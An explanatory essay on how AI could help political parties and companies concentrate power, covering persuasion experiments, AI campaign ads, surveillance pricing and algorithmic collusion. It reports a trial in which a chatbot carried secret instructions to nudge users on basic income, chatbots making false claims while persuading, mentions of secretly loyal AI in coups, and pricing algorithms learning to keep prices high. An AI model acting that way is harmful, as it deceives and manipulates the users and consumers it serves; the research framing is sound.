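# AI, votes and capital: how organisations could concentrate power, whether checks and balances suffice, and the case for giving power to individuals

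## Why would AI that helps organisations win votes or profit be a danger?

Political parties need votes to govern, and companies need profit to survive. Artificial intelligence (AI) can help with both. An AI system can estimate how people will respond to a policy, message or price, write the message, and do work that an organisation used to hire staff to do. Much of this help is welcome, but in recent years some researchers have argued that it could also make organisations depend less on people. When an organisation can win votes or profit more easily and needs fewer people to do its work, its leaders have less reason to care what people want. These researchers fear that this could lead to power concentration, where a small group can get the outcomes it wants even if everyone else resists.

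The argument is about people and organisations, and it assumes that AI does what its operators want. It leaves out the separate and much-discussed danger of AI systems that pursue their own goals.

AI specialists take power concentration seriously. In late 2025, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts on 24 risks from AI. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing each other's reasoning. On average, the experts put the chance that "power centralization" would cause catastrophic harm by 2030 at 18 per cent if companies and governments carried on as they were, and at 11 per cent if they took pragmatic precautions. When the whole panel was asked to pick three top concerns, 23.5 per cent included it, second only to weapons and cyberattacks.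 The 18 per cent is not an estimate of the chance that a small group comes to rule, because "catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths or a financial loss above $100 billion, and the description of the risk covered unequal sharing of AI's benefits as well as concentrated power.

### Why the pursuit of votes and profit usually serves the public

The standard comparison between parties and firms comes from the American economist Anthony Downs, who set it out in 1957 in the book *An Economic Theory of Democracy* and in a journal article, *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy*. Downs asked why the people in charge of a government would want to maximise social welfare, which most economists writing about government at the time assumed was its job. He supposed that politicians are like a coal miner, who serves others by digging coal but digs it to earn an income. He therefore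 modelled a party as a team of people who seek office for the income, prestige and power that come with it. Such parties "formulate policy strictly as a means of gaining votes". A government in this model resembles an entrepreneur who sells policies for votes instead of products for money, and any good policy is a by-product of seeking votes.

An organisation seeks votes, as the term is used here, when it chooses policies, messages and tactics by how many votes it expects them to win, and it seeks profit when it chooses products, prices and tactics by how much profit it expects them to make.

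Strom (1990) argues in *A Behavioral Theory of Competitive Political Parties* that real parties want votes, office and policy all at once, and that pure vote-seekers are unlikely to exist. Strom models a party's behaviour as a weighted sum of vote-seeking, office-seeking and policy-seeking. The British Labour party's 1983 platform, which Strom calls "electorally suicidal", is hard to explain if vote-seeking carries nearly all the weight. Downs's assumption describes the pressure on parties better than it describes what politicians feel. A party that neglects votes for long enough stays out of office, much as a company that neglects profit eventually closes, whatever its managers care about. If AI makes vote-winning tactics cheaper and more reliable, the parties that use them will hold office more often.

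An organisation's pursuit of votes or profit serves the public as long as people can judge what they get, can go elsewhere, and are needed. A baker who cares only about money still sells good bread if customers can tell it from bad and can buy from another baker down the street. Voters can likewise expect tolerable government from politicians who care only about office, as long as they can tell whether life has improved and have an opposition party to turn to.

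People also have a less visible influence, which comes from being needed. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the explicit influence people exert by voting and buying from the implicit influence they have because economies and states depend on their labour, taxes and military service. It puts US consumer spending at around 70 per cent of GDP and payments for labour at around 60 per cent. The economy consists mostly of people making things for other people. A company or government that treats people badly enough runs short of workers, customers or soldiers.

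Downs thought the pursuit of votes could turn out badly. With perfect information, every citizen's vote would carry the same weight and no one could persuade anyone. But when information takes time and money to get, Downs argued, persuaders appear who present only the facts that suit them, and people who can pay for persuasion gain more than one vote's worth of influence. Voters have little reason to check these claims. Studying the parties is worthwhile only if p × B > C, where p is the chance of casting the deciding vote, B is what the better party is worth to the voter, and C is the value of the time and money the study takes. If, for illustration, p were one in a million and B were $10,000, p × B would be one cent. Downs concluded that political ignorance is rational for most citizens.

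AI could make this weakness worse by making persuasion cheaper, or it could reduce it by giving voters a quick and honest account of which party did what.

Competition is a weak check on a company whose customers cannot leave. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026), a study of human rights in the European Union, finds concentrated power most troubling where people cannot understand a decision, negotiate conditions, change providers or obtain a review. A rival product does not help someone whose employer, bank or public office has already chosen the system.

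### Power, capital and the checks on both

In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs define power as an actor's ability to "secure outcomes it favours, including over the resistance of others", a definition adapted from the sociologist Max Weber. They call AI-driven concentration of power extreme only if AI lets a single actor or small group acquire the power, if that actor or group severely disempowers a majority of people, and if the new order becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. A company that grows rich on a good AI product meets at most the first condition.

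Power today is unequal but still fairly spread out. Almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections, but more than two billion live in electoral democracies, according to *Extreme power concentration*, researcher Rose Hadshar's profile for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. Walmart, which the profile lists as the company with the largest revenue, takes in the equivalent of about 0.6 per cent of world GDP.

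One reason power is spread widely is that nearly everyone can work, while far fewer people own much capital, meaning wealth that yields income or control, such as company shares, data centres and money to invest. The LessWrong post *Extreme power concentration* uses this difference to argue that if owners of capital can use machines for work they used to pay people to do, income and bargaining strength will move from the many to the few. It argues that competition between AI companies would not reverse this shift, because the gains would go to owners of capital whichever company won.

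Societies also have checks and balances, arrangements by which separate holders of power can block, expose or remove one another. In *Sense-making about extreme power concentration*, notes prompted by exchanges with Nora Ammann, one of the co-authors of *Gradual Disempowerment*, Hadshar lists three kinds:

- Formal checks exist in law. Elections and courts are examples, as are legislatures and regulators.
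- Hard-power checks exist because many different people hold money, can earn it, or bear arms, so that someone is usually strong enough to resist.
- Soft checks rest on access to information, and on truth often being more convincing than lies.

Hadshar's main observation is that losing one of these checks makes the others easier to remove. If a president wants to ignore a court ruling, officials and police can refuse to go along, newspapers can report the defiance, and opponents can pay for a campaign or call a strike. But if AI systems staff the offices, the president's allies control what most people read, and strikes no longer stop production, little is left to make the president obey the ruling. The courts may also be lost first, and a president whom no court restrains can close the newspapers and seize the opponents' companies.

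*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes voting as a way for people to restrict what a government can do. It points out that a government can also restrict the people, for instance by limiting free speech, and that those in power may be better placed to use AI to do this.

### Concentration that someone plans and concentration that nobody plans

Some writers consider deliberate seizures of power. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group could seize a state using AI systems that are openly loyal to its leaders, systems with secret loyalties, or exclusive access to the most capable systems. Others describe power becoming concentrated without anyone intending it. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, is deeply uncomfortable with the "overnight" and accidental concentration of power in the industry (Angelo, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario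 Amodei expresses deep discomfort*).

Hadshar distinguishes planned from unplanned concentration of power by asking whether we should imagine some actor consciously trying to bring it about. A ten-year scheme by a cabal of politicians to turn a democracy into a dictatorship is planned. If companies release ever more persuasive systems because their rivals do, and people lose the ability to tell what is true, the result is unplanned, even if it all happens within months. Most real cases would probably mix the two.

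When the pursuit of votes or profit concentrates power, it usually does so without anyone planning it. A party can try to win the next election, or a company to have a good quarter, without thinking about power at all. This affects which remedies would work, because auditors who would catch a conspirator would find nothing wrong with an organisation that is only keeping up with its competitors.

Power could also pass to AI systems themselves. In a post about their report, Davidson and colleagues distinguish a misaligned superhuman AI seizing power for itself from an AI seizing power for the small group that controls it. If AI does what its operators want, the first danger does not arise. But the line between people holding power through AI and AI holding it is still blurred, because managers and officials under competitive pressure may hand over one decision after another until they decide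 very little themselves.

*Paths to extreme power concentration*, by the pseudonymous author nonplus (2026), estimates a chance of about 23 per cent that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future. It assumes that AI is obedient and that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, arrives this century. Routes that involve a head of government make up most of the total. Routes that involve only the leader of an AI company add up to about 8 per cent, which is lower mainly because a company has to get past its own government. These figures are one person's gut estimates, partly fed through a simple model, and the ranges are wide. The total is less useful than the reasoning behind the split, which is that a government can stop a company that becomes too powerful, but it is less clear who can stop the government.

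### The argument in four premises

The case for moving power away from organisations that run on AI, and towards individuals, has four premises:

1. AI makes organisations markedly better at getting votes or profit.
2. Past some point, this serves people worse.
3. Checks and balances will not correct it.
4. Power held by individuals would do better.

Premises 1 to 3 describe a danger, and premise 4 describes a remedy. All three premises about the danger need support. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentration alone does not establish catastrophe or permanent disempowerment. One also has to explain how influence becomes harmful and why the available corrections fail. Because the danger depends on all three premises, someone who gives premise 1 an 80 per cent chance, and gives premises 2 and 3 the same chance if the earlier ones hold, should give the danger only about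 a 51 per cent chance.

Experiments and field data are the most direct evidence for or against premise 1. They would support it if they showed that AI-written messages or AI-set prices bring in clearly more votes or profit than skilled people manage, in real campaigns and markets as well as in the laboratory. Small or short-lived effects would count against it, as would evidence that voters and customers use AI to see through the tactics. Election results and market shares are a poor guide, because if every party adopts the same tool, none may gain a seat even if all of them have become better at swaying voters.

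Premise 2 depends on votes and profit being proxies, measurable targets that stand in for what people want. A party can win a vote by giving the voter what she wants or by changing what she believes, and AI may make both easier. The premise holds if, beyond some level of skill, changing beliefs becomes the easier way to win. Evidence for it would be cases in which votes or profit rose while people ended up poorer, sicker or regretting their choice. Kulveit and colleagues cite the tobacco industry, which for decades used its money to influence state policy and public attitudes. Evidence against it would be findings that better prediction mostly leads parties to adopt policies that voters still approve of years later, and companies to sell things that buyers are still glad to own.

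Downs's model can't support premise 3, because it assumes that a governing party never restricts its opponents' political freedom. Evidence for the premise would come from governments that used AI to survive elections or court rulings that would otherwise have removed them, from regulators who learned of an abuse too late to act, and from states that already need their citizens less, such as those that live on oil revenue. Evidence against it would include governments that lost elections despite an advantage in AI, and companies that courts broke up or forced to change course. 80,000 Hours argues that electorates, civil society and the media will fight to keep their power, and so will most of today's powerful people, who stand to lose if one small group wins. Past cases can settle only part of the question, because no government or company has yet been able to replace most of the people it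 relies on.

Premise 4 does not follow from the other three, because someone could accept the whole danger and still prefer stronger courts and regulators to a wider distribution of AI, capital or decision rights. The premise would be supported by trials in which people with their own loyal AI agent got better terms from companies or voted more in line with their own aims, and by countries where broad ownership of capital has kept governments answerable. It would be weakened if the agents that organisations can afford routinely beat the ones individuals can afford, or if capable AI in millions of hands led to crimes and accidents that nobody could contain. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats neither concentration nor diffusion as automatically safe, and asks whether anyone could still monitor and govern the most powerful capabilities if they were diffused.

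## How much can AI help an organisation win votes?

How many votes AI can win depends on how many people it reaches and how much it changes their opinions. Most experiments measure only the change in opinion. Researchers pay people to chat with an AI model instructed to change their minds on a political question, and ask for their opinions before and after. These experiments have mostly found large effects, but a long trial under more everyday conditions, published in November 2026, found a very small one.

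### What one conversation can do

Before the 2024 US presidential election, Hause Lin and colleagues asked 2,306 Americans how likely they were to vote for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. Each person then exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot instructed to argue for one of the two, respectfully and factually. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, put the effect at around 2 to 3 points on a 0–100 scale. People who had opposed the chatbot's candidate moved the most, and about a third of the effect remained a month later.

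This does not mean that 2 or 3 per cent of voters changed their vote, because someone whose support for a candidate rises from 30 to 33 probably still votes for the other one. The effect is still larger than that of the average political advertising, which by a realistic estimate shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point.

Lin and colleagues found a much larger effect, in double digits on the same scale, when their chatbots argued about a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. This is probably because most Americans had made up their minds about Trump years earlier and had thought much less about psychedelics. Similar experiments around the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland gave results like those in the US, according to Nature Asia's press release *Artificial intelligence* (2025). In all three countries, the chatbots that argued for right-wing candidates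 made more false claims than the others. The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) examines what makes a chatbot persuasive. Almost 77,000 British adults talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The most capable models tested were OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 and an early version of Grok-3, from Elon Musk's company xAI. These were among the most advanced models in May 2025, and companies have released several stronger generations since.

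Larger models were more persuasive, but only by about 1.6 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the computing power used to train them. Further training could do more, with the best method improving persuasiveness by up to 51 per cent. In that method, the researchers trained a second model on past conversations to predict which reply would shift someone's opinion most. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the second model picked one. This raised the effect of a small model from about 6 points to about 9, matching a version of GPT-4o, a far larger model.

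The instructions mattered too. Models told to pack the conversation with facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.6 points, against 8.3 for models simply told to be persuasive. Telling a model about the person it was talking to, which many people fear most, added less than half a point. Vargiu and Nai report that the researchers estimated a shift of 16 points on average, and 26 among people who had disagreed at the start, when all the methods were combined.

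Each extra factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion, but the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. An organisation that trained a model only to persuade would probably get one that misinforms people more often.

These results weaken the fear that the organisations with the largest models will have by far the most persuasive ones. After some extra training, a small model that anyone can download was nearly as persuasive as the leading models. A well-funded party may therefore gain little lasting advantage from the quality of its chatbot, because its opponents can have one nearly as good.

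### Chatbots against skilled people

Persuasive AI gives an organisation something new only if it persuades better than the people the organisation could hire. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with increasingly skilled human persuaders. British participants rated a policy, discussed it in writing with a person or an AI, usually for about 14 minutes, and rated it again.

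AI moved opinion by about 13 points, compared with 4.7 for ordinary people recruited online, 7.2 for the best performers in a four-round persuasion tournament and 8.3 for 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters did less well than AI even though they had chosen the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. Among participants who opposed the policy at the start, 48 per cent supported it after talking with AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking with a person.

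The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. This narrowed the AI's lead from 6.0 points to 4.1. The lead disappeared only when the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as a person. The debaters' replies had averaged 54 words and taken about a minute and a half, while the AI's had averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once.

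AI's advantage in these conversations therefore came mainly from how much information it could supply. This helps a campaign only if voters read what the AI sends, and people who aren't being paid to take part may not read 294-word replies. The advantage also extended to people's actions. In another of the experiments, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money to the charity Save the Children.

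Campaigns also use advertisements, which *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared with chatbots. In August 2025, some of the study's American participants watched a 30-to-60-second video of a person arguing that illegal immigrants should be eligible for lower college fees, while others discussed the question with one of four chatbots. The video raised support by 13.5 percentage points and the chatbots by 20.3 on average. On the minimum wage, the effects were 5.9 points for the video and 13.6 for the chatbots, but the video figure is an adjusted estimate from an earlier study because a technical fault left the video blank.

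Chen and colleagues also found that Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least. Instructions to rely on facts made some models slightly more persuasive but OpenAI's GPT-4.1 clearly less so, which means the most effective approach from the 2025 experiments does not work for every model.

The comparison with videos makes chatbots look more useful to a campaign than they are. In a typical conversation the chatbot wrote 614 words, which take longer to read than the video takes to watch. A campaign can also show an advertisement to people who never asked to see it, but a chatbot only reaches people who are willing to talk to it.

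### From opinions to actions

A party gains votes only from supporters who turn out. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots could get people to act. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, AI models asked people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and democratic reform. Signing meant going to a separate website and entering a name and email address. The conversations raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a chat about a non-political topic.

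How far a version of the chatbot shifted opinion did not correlate with how many signatures it gained. Fact-heavy conversations were among the best at changing opinions but the least effective of eight approaches at getting signatures. They produced a gain of 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 points for a chatbot that could mix all the techniques. The increase in signing came mostly from people who already supported the cause.

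This suggests that AI could help a party most by getting its own supporters to vote, an effect that experiments on changing minds would not measure. But signing a petition online takes less effort than voting, and the researchers had again paid people to take part in the conversation.

### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

In May 2025, people who asked Grok, xAI's public chatbot, about baseball or sinus treatments started getting replies that also brought up a supposed genocide of white South Africans. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, use the episode to illustrate a widely shared fear that a company that controls a popular chatbot could influence what millions of people believe by changing its instructions or training. People noticed Grok's remarks because they were so out of place. Velez and colleagues tested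 what would happen if a chatbot did the same thing subtly.

They built a chatbot with the features people expect, such as web search and voice, and invited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. Everyone used an ordinary version for four weeks, to get familiar with it and come to trust it. In August 2026 the researchers randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups:

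- 1,422 people spent eight weeks with a chatbot that had secret instructions to argue against their own view of universal basic income (UBI), a policy of regular cash payments to everyone without conditions.
- 1,106 people spent the eight weeks with the ordinary version.
- 632 people also used the ordinary version, and then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view of UBI.

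Under the secret instructions, the chatbot could mention UBI only when a conversation already touched on jobs, money, taxes or automation. It could then add a sentence or two for or against UBI, at most once per conversation.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The single open conversation moved them by 0.49 points, about ten times as much. In standard deviations, which measure how widely people's answers vary, the shifts were 0.034 and 0.36. Velez and colleagues also treated one of their questions, about paying every adult citizen $1,500 a month, as if it were a ballot measure. The hidden persuasion would have shifted the vote by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21.

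The first obstacle was bringing up UBI at all. Velez and colleagues had expected nearly everyone in the hidden-persuasion group to encounter it, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economics story to the chatbot's daily news page and suggested economic topics on its home page. Even then, only 60 per cent of the group ever encountered UBI, and it came up in only about 3.4 per cent of their conversations. Most other political subjects would probably have been harder to bring up, since economic problems appeared in 1.8 per cent of conversations on the platform, compared with 0.3 per cent for immigration and 0.04 per cent for abortion.

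This shortage of openings explains only part of the result. The secret instructions raised the share of people who heard the chatbot argue its assigned side by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect by that share gives a rough estimate of the effect on the people whom the argument actually reached:

0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

That is still only about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose habits gave the chatbot more openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with few openings, but their opinions moved no further. A passing remark seems to be a weak form of persuasion, even when repeated often. The sentences about UBI typically totalled 54 words in a hidden-persuasion conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

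The chatbot could persuade people. In an earlier part of the trial, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with it, and gave some of them a version that presented social media favourably. Opinions moved by 0.17 standard deviations, and more than half of that shift remained three weeks later. The slanted version was much more persuasive when people discussed the subject it was slanted on.

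### Would people notice?

To have a larger effect, a company would have to make its chatbot raise politics more often or argue harder, and either would be easier to notice. People who used even the restrained version were slightly more likely to say that it was biased or trying to persuade them, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Velez and colleagues conclude that manipulation has a commercial cost and that outside auditors could catch it by regularly sending a chatbot the same questions and checking whether its answers change.

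The commercial cost of the slant may be small, though. During the eight weeks, people with the slanted chatbot sent about as many messages as the others and trusted their chatbot about as much, but they reported being less keen to use it later. Someone with years of conversations stored in a chatbot might put up with a bias they dislike, especially if its rivals seem no better.

Suspicion makes people harder to persuade. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. Some first read a warning that ChatGPT was biased against their party. The strongest warning reduced the effect of the conversation by 28 per cent, so most of the effect remained. People who read that warning argued back more, and the share who completely reversed their opinion fell from 34 per cent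 to 22 per cent. DiGiuseppe and Robison expect such suspicions to spread as politicians accuse chatbots of bias and as AI companies and their executives donate more to campaigns.

### What the trial leaves open

The trial tested a single issue, which Velez and colleagues chose because few Americans have firm views about it. They expect even smaller effects on a more divisive issue or in a prominent election. They also paid people to have at least ten conversations a week, which gave the chatbot more opportunities than it would normally get.

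Other features of the study may have made the danger look smaller than it is. The researchers changed only the chatbot's instructions, while a company could also make it draw on biased sources or train the model itself to be more persuasive, which worked well in the 2025 experiments. The company could also have the chatbot favour one side slightly on hundreds of subjects instead of arguing about one, although that would give auditors more chances to notice. The participants knew they were in a study and might meet persuasive material, and four weeks is a short time to build trust.

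The effect was so small that the researchers cancelled a follow-up survey planned for four weeks later, so it is also unclear how long the effect lasted.

### From effects to votes

A small effect on many people can win more votes than a large effect on a few. The gain is roughly the share of voters reached multiplied by the share of those voters who change sides.

Open persuasion can reach only the people who ask chatbots about elections. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey in which 8 per cent of US adults said they did this. Suppose that all of them voted and had an openly persuasive conversation. For hidden persuasion, suppose that half of all voters used the same slanted chatbot. The effects in the table come from the UBI trial, except for the 3 per cent, which takes the upper end of Lin and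 colleagues' result and treats each point as if it were a vote.

| Kind of persuasion | Voters reached | Of these, change sides | Gain in share of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open conversation about a little-known policy | 8% | 21% | 1.7 points |
| Open conversation about a well-known candidate | 8% | 3% | 0.24 points |
| Hidden remarks in a widely used chatbot | 50% | 1% | 0.5 points |

The 1 per cent in the last row already accounts for the 40 per cent of people who never encountered the topic through the chatbot, so it needs no further reduction.

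In an election with a million voters, half a point means that 5,000 people change sides, enough to overturn a lead of almost 10,000 votes. Few elections are that close, but Velez and colleagues warn that effects of this size could matter in those that are.

These estimates are uncertain and probably too high. The trial estimated a gain of 1 percentage point, but the margin of error runs from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 3.7, so the true effect on votes could be zero. People's views on UBI are also easier to change than their choice of party. Many of the 8 per cent who consult chatbots about elections probably follow politics closely, and the opinions of such people tend to be the hardest to change.

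Whoever controls a widely used chatbot stands to gain most. A party with an excellent chatbot must first get voters to talk to it, but a company whose chatbot half the country uses already has that reach, as would a government that could tell the company what to do. The evidence that AI makes organisations markedly better at winning votes is therefore weak for ordinary parties and somewhat stronger for those who control such a chatbot, although even for them the measured effect is small.

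Chatbots may also come to reach more voters, though for now people rarely bring up elections with them. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of US conversations with Claude in late September 2026, in which about 0.5 per cent involved elections or voting and about 0.01 per cent included requests for advice on how to vote. Broader political questions are more common. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) describes research by Jonathan Nagler of New York University, which found that they made up between 5 and 18 per cent of queries in two collections of chatbot conversations. Most asked for facts, such as the date of an election, and far fewer asked for a judgement.

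Kevin Greene of Princeton University found that most types of chatbot answer about when, where and how to vote were accurate about 92 to 95 per cent of the time, though accuracy was lower in Spanish. If chatbots are as accurate about the parties, they could reduce the time and effort that Downs said voters need to become informed.

### What campaigns did in the 2026 midterms

In the US midterm elections of November 2026, AI was most visible in advertisements. Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads, more than 3,000 times as much as in the 2024 elections (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). Groups affiliated with the Republicans produced 90 per cent of the ads. As of October, no federal rules governed them (Dale Leal, 2026, *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*).

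Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) reported that Republicans said AI-generated ads were cheaper and easier to make than ordinary ones. AI also let them show things that had never happened. Political Wire's *$137 Million in AI-Generated Ads Flood the Midterms* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that some ads placed Democratic candidates beside polarising figures such as Hillary Clinton. In Texas, a group called Citizens for Sanity posted six ads with AI-generated content mocking James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate. PolitiFact reported that in one of them, a lifelike Talarico appears to declare that "Jesus Christ was a radical feminist."

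Talarico won, and Republicans lost heavily up and down the ballot. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, reported that Republican strategists thought campaigns were still learning how to use AI in their ads. The defeat is consistent with the ads having little effect, but doesn't prove it, because Republicans might have lost by more without them. Measuring the effect would require comparing similar voters who did and did not see the ads.

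The effect may be small, because political advertising of any kind moves few votes. AI also makes ads cheaper to produce but not cheaper to show to people, and the $187 million was spent on showing them. Some political operatives also feared that fakes would annoy voters or make the campaigns behind them look dishonest. But Cailin O'Connor, an epistemologist at the University of California, Irvine, argues in Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) that a fake can leave bad feelings about a politician even in people who know it is fake.

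The ads were fake videos, so viewers could not ask questions or raise objections, but AI did best in experiments when it held a conversation. In the 2025 experiments, a conversation with GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a written message from the same model. KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates* describes how some candidates have begun to use AI for personal contact with voters. These candidates have to get voters to talk to the AI, which the researchers had to pay people to do.

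## How much can AI help a company profit at its customers' expense?

A company can raise its profit without making its customers worse off. Suppose a good costs 2 to make and a buyer would pay up to 10 for it. Selling it creates 8 of value, and the price determines how the company and the buyer split it. At a price of 7, the company earns 5 and the buyer gains 3. Economists call her gain, the difference between what the good is worth to her and what she pays, consumer surplus. If AI lowers the cost to 1, or improves the good so that it is worth 12 to her, the company can earn more while she gains as much as before. But if AI only helps the company work out that she would pay 9, raising the price to 9 increases its profit by 2 and reduces her surplus by the same amount.

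A company's accounts don't separate profit made at customers' expense from other profit, so rising profits are poor evidence that AI harms customers. Researchers and regulators have looked for more direct evidence on three practices: tailoring prices to individual buyers, using pricing algorithms that keep prices high without any agreement between sellers, and having AI assistants recommend products that make money for the assistant's owner.

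### A price for each buyer

Personalised pricing, which critics call surveillance pricing, means using data about a person to set the price that person sees. Suppose three buyers value a good at 10, 7 and 4, and each unit costs 2 to make. If the company has to charge everyone the same, a price of 10 brings one sale and a profit of 8, a price of 7 brings two sales and a profit of 10, and a price of 4 brings three sales and a profit of 6. So it charges 7. The first buyer pays 3 less than the good is worth to them, the second pays exactly what it is worth to them, and the third doesn't buy.

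If AI could tell the company what each buyer would pay, it could charge 10, 7 and 4 and make a profit of 8 + 5 + 2 = 15. All three buyers would now have the good, but each would pay all that it was worth to them. Of the 5 in extra profit, 3 comes from charging the first buyer more and 2 from the new sale to the third.

The company could also use the same data only to offer the third buyer a discount, as cinemas do for students. That would raise its profit without costing the other two buyers anything.

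| Prices | Buyers who get the good | Profit | Left to buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 for everyone | 2 | 10 | 3 |
| 7, with a discount to 4 for the third buyer | 3 | 12 | 3 |
| 10, 7 and 4 | 3 | 15 | 0 |

The company makes the most profit in the last row, so it has a reason to go further than the discount. But a 50 per cent rise in profit is the most it could get from these buyers. Real estimates contain errors, and a company that guesses too high loses the sale.

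Smalley (2026), in *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide*, reports that many people suspect grocery shops, ride-hailing companies and airlines of already doing this, but that public evidence is limited. In 2022 the retailer Target paid $5 million to settle a lawsuit in which Californian prosecutors accused it of showing people different prices in the car park and in the shop. In 2025 a reporter in San Francisco changed a web browser's location and found that people in Phoenix and the Midwest paid less for the same New York hotel rooms. New York's city council cited a whistleblower who said a ride-hailing company's app charged people more when their phone batteries were low. Campaigners have long accused the grocery chain Kroger of personalising prices, which Kroger denies.

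In the Target and hotel cases, prices varied with customers' locations, which is much cruder than estimating the most each person would pay. The practice the whistleblower alleged comes closer, because someone with a dying phone may have no other way home.

Better evidence may come soon, because in October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, ordered nine companies to explain how they set prices. They are Delta, United, JetBlue, Uber, Lyft, DoorDash, Instacart, Target and Walmart (James, 2026, *Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"*). Each has 45 days to answer. The orders are part of a market study, and the FTC has not found that any of the nine broke the law.

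The FTC is also asking how some of these companies pay their drivers and couriers. An employer can apply the arithmetic of the three buyers in reverse by offering each worker the least he or she will accept. According to Smalley's *FTC to probe major companies over personalized pricing and pay* (2026), the agency's chair, Andrew Ferguson, said people deserve to know if companies use their data to set their prices or pay. James adds that offers to drivers may depend on how they use their phones and which offers they accepted before.

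New Jersey, Connecticut and Maryland have already banned surveillance pricing, and Seattle followed in October 2026. On 12 November, New York's city council voted 44 to 5 to stop businesses from using algorithms and personal data to charge people different prices for the same thing. As of 14 November the mayor had not signed the bill, which would take effect a year after becoming law, according to *New York City's surveillance pricing ban bill and the FTC's draft policy* (2026). The city could then fine a company up to $1,000 for each violation. New York State's legislature passed a similar bill in June, but the governor had still not signed it in mid-November.

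The city's bill allows genuine and transparent discounts, such as loyalty schemes and lower prices for students and veterans. This exemption could matter a great deal, because a company can charge people different prices by setting a high price and giving some of them discounts. In the example, the company could post a price of 10, send the second and third buyers coupons worth 3 and 6, and bring in the same 15 as before. Whether the ban stops this will depend on which discounts the city accepts as transparent.

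In August 2026 the FTC proposed a milder rule, a draft policy statement that would make companies disclose personalised prices in certain circumstances. Disclosure helps a buyer who can go elsewhere, but if nobody else sells the good, the first buyer in the example gains little from learning that the price of 10 was set for her. The Center for American Progress' *5 Ways the FTC Can Protect Americans From AI-Fueled Surveillance Pricing* argues that the agency should also limit how businesses use personal data.

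### How pricing algorithms learn to keep prices high

Competition normally limits what a seller can charge, because customers leave for a cheaper rival. Sellers can avoid this by agreeing to keep prices high, which competition law forbids. They can also keep prices high without an agreement, which economists call tacit collusion.

Suppose two rival shops each earn 10 a day by charging a high price. If one undercuts the other, it earns 14 that day, a gain of 4. But if its rival responds with three days of low prices, during which each shop earns 7 a day, the shop that cut its price first loses 9. If both shops expect this response, they both keep their prices high without having to communicate.

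Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether simple learning programs would discover this by trial and error. They simulated a market with two sellers and gave each a program that could choose among 15 prices. The programs used Q-learning, a method that keeps a table with a score for every possible action in every possible situation. Here the situation was the pair of prices that the two sellers had charged last time. This makes 225 situations and, with 15 possible next prices in each, 3,375 scores. After every round, the program updated the score of the price it had just tried:

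new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit just earned + δ × best score in the next situation)

The number α sets how fast new experience replaces old, and δ, which was 0.95 in the main version, sets how much future profit counts. The last term makes collusion possible. A price cut may earn a lot today, but if it leads to a situation in which the rival also charges little, the best score available there is low, which lowers the score of the cut.

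Calvano and colleagues measured the programs' profits on a scale from 0 per cent, the profit under ordinary competition, to 100 per cent, the profit the two sellers would earn if they acted as a single monopolist. Across different settings, the programs ended up between 70 and 90 per cent. No one had instructed them to cooperate, and they could not communicate.

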